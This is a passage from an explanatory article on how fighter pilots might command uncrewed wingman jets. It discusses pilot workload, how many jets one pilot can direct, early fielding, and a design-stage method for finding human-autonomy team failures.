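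The Air Force does make this kind of comparison in experiments with a simpler machine. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI* describes an iPad assistant that searches manuals when something goes wrong. Twenty-four students at the Air Force's test pilot school flew a Learjet through safety scenarios with and without the assistant, so researchers could compare their workload, decisions and ability to diagnose ambiguous failures. The researchers used a simulator for cascading failures too dangerous to attempt in flight.

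The project team was still analysing the results when FlightGlobal reported on the work. The experiment can show whether the assistant makes pilots better at handling failures, which is augmentation under disturbance. It can't test for synergy, because a program that searches manuals doesn't fly the aircraft by itself. The experiment's design would still be a good starting point for testing the uncrewed jets, because every participant experienced both conditions.

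### Two jets or eight

The Air Force plans to pair two uncrewed jets with each fighter, though Military Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026) reports that tests suggest pilots may manage more. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that past proposals ranged from three to eight per fighter, and that it isn't clear how many the service now expects one person to direct. The number greatly affects staffing, since directing 500 uncrewed jets at once would take 250 pilots in the air at two jets each, but only 63 at eight each.

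The number of uncrewed jets a pilot can command depends on fan-out, and a fighter pilot has less attention to spare than someone at a desk. Suppose flying and fighting leave the pilot 30% of their time for the uncrewed jets, and checking on one and giving it an order takes 15 seconds. With two jets, each can get an order every 100 seconds. With eight, each has to operate on its own for 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. Commanding all eight as a group would save time but reduce oversight, as Perkins found.

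Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, raised this problem at a training and simulation conference on 1 December 2026. He said that the mental load was already overwhelming operators, and that the service risked "drowning people in the data" once it had connected all its systems. He compared what pilots need to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

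Trevithick's report gives no measurements to support Cropsey's warning, so the warning is an expert's judgement. Still, Cropsey works for the office that is buying the jets and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their problems.

Cropsey proposes using technology to interpret the data and present the pilot with a few simple decisions. This would reduce workload, but Mercado's participants caught more bad plans when the display gave them more detail. A display simple enough for combat may leave out the detail that would reveal a mistake. The program that selects the data can also make mistakes, which are hard for the pilot to notice because the missing information never appears.

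Part of the problem is that the Air Force has concentrated on tablets in the cockpit, which draw the pilot's eyes down. In July 2026 BAE Systems presented a prototype helmet that projects information onto the visor, with twice the display area of current models. A visor lets pilots keep watching the sky, but they still have to understand everything it displays. The company didn't tie the helmet to a particular aircraft programme or say when it might enter service.

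### The case for fielding early

The Air Force plans to learn much of this by using the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* describes a "learning campaign" that combines tests by the manufacturers, independent evaluations at Edwards Air Force Base and assessments by an Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada. The unit's work should prepare the force before the first production aircraft arrive. Stassis reports that airmen from Creech Air Force Base have already flown the Anduril jet in an exercise to develop basic tactics and procedures.

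This approach makes sense because nobody can fully work out tactics for a team that doesn't exist yet, and a short laboratory session with strangers reveals little about habits that take months to form. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that people in simulated rescues used a machine's autonomous mode more as they became familiar with it, so early use is a poor guide to later use. Some problems also appear only at scale, as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests did in San Francisco.

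The Air Force orders the jets in lots, which limits the risk somewhat, and the number it buys will depend partly on how well each company delivers. It could use the first lots to find out what pilots can manage, then change the software or the displays before most of the fleet arrives.

But experience doesn't automatically make a team better. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite Kelly and colleagues, who found that people overestimated their AI teammates and didn't fully learn their strengths and weaknesses, even after repeated experience and feedback. A person who hands more work to a machine may therefore be relying on it too much. Waymo also learned from problems it caused in San Francisco, and learning the same way in air combat could kill people.

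So far, the public evidence that early use improves these teams consists of exercises and plans rather than measured improvement. The Experimental Operations Unit could measure improvement by scoring the same missions at intervals, with and without the uncrewed jets, and recording failures as well as successes. Without such records, the Air Force would find it hard to tell whether pilots had become better at teaming or had only got used to the aircraft.

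### Looking for team failures at the design stage

Designers can also look for some of these problems before anyone flies. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for this. ("Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier point on a project's timeline.) It has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, with both following a cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
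2. Mark every point at which one passes something to the other.
3. Check each of these points against a general list of possible failures.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures to fit the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The list in the third step covers both the machine and the person. For the machine, it includes how often the output is acceptable, whether errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input changes the output a lot. It also includes how the machine handles uncertainty and how well it performs near the limits of what its designers planned for. For the person, it includes whether they will use the output as intended, misuse it, deliberately abuse it or ignore it.

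Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary program that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. The example was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly, and the program gives a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. The analysts trace this problem backwards to two possible causes: unusual data, and a program that keeps changing its answer after small changes in its input. Tracing it forwards, they find that the controller may accept the advice without understanding it, or may learn to ignore the program.

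Each cause and effect calls for a different remedy. Designers could make the program work safely somewhat beyond the conditions they expect, or have it warn the controller when it nears its limits, though Larwood and colleagues admit that those limits can be hard to detect. The organisation could also watch for controllers who accept or reject an unusual share of the program's advice.

The same analysis could be useful for the uncrewed jets. Suppose a jet reports that it is leaving a patrol while the pilot is avoiding a missile. The pilot may not read the message and later assume the patrol area is still covered. A designer who found this problem on a diagram could have the jet repeat the message until the pilot responds, or ask another jet to take over the patrol. But checking one message at a time can miss the problem that worries Cropsey. Eight jets might each send clear and useful messages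 but together send more than a pilot can read. Analysts would therefore also have to add up the demands on the pilot at the busiest moments.

Larwood and colleagues, who work for Synoptix, don't test whether their method finds failures that other methods miss. Analysts can list only the failures they can imagine, and an unfamiliar situation may produce others. The Air Force could test the method by having analysts list the team failures they expect before its experimental unit flies a new version of the software. It could then count how many of the failures that occur were on the list.
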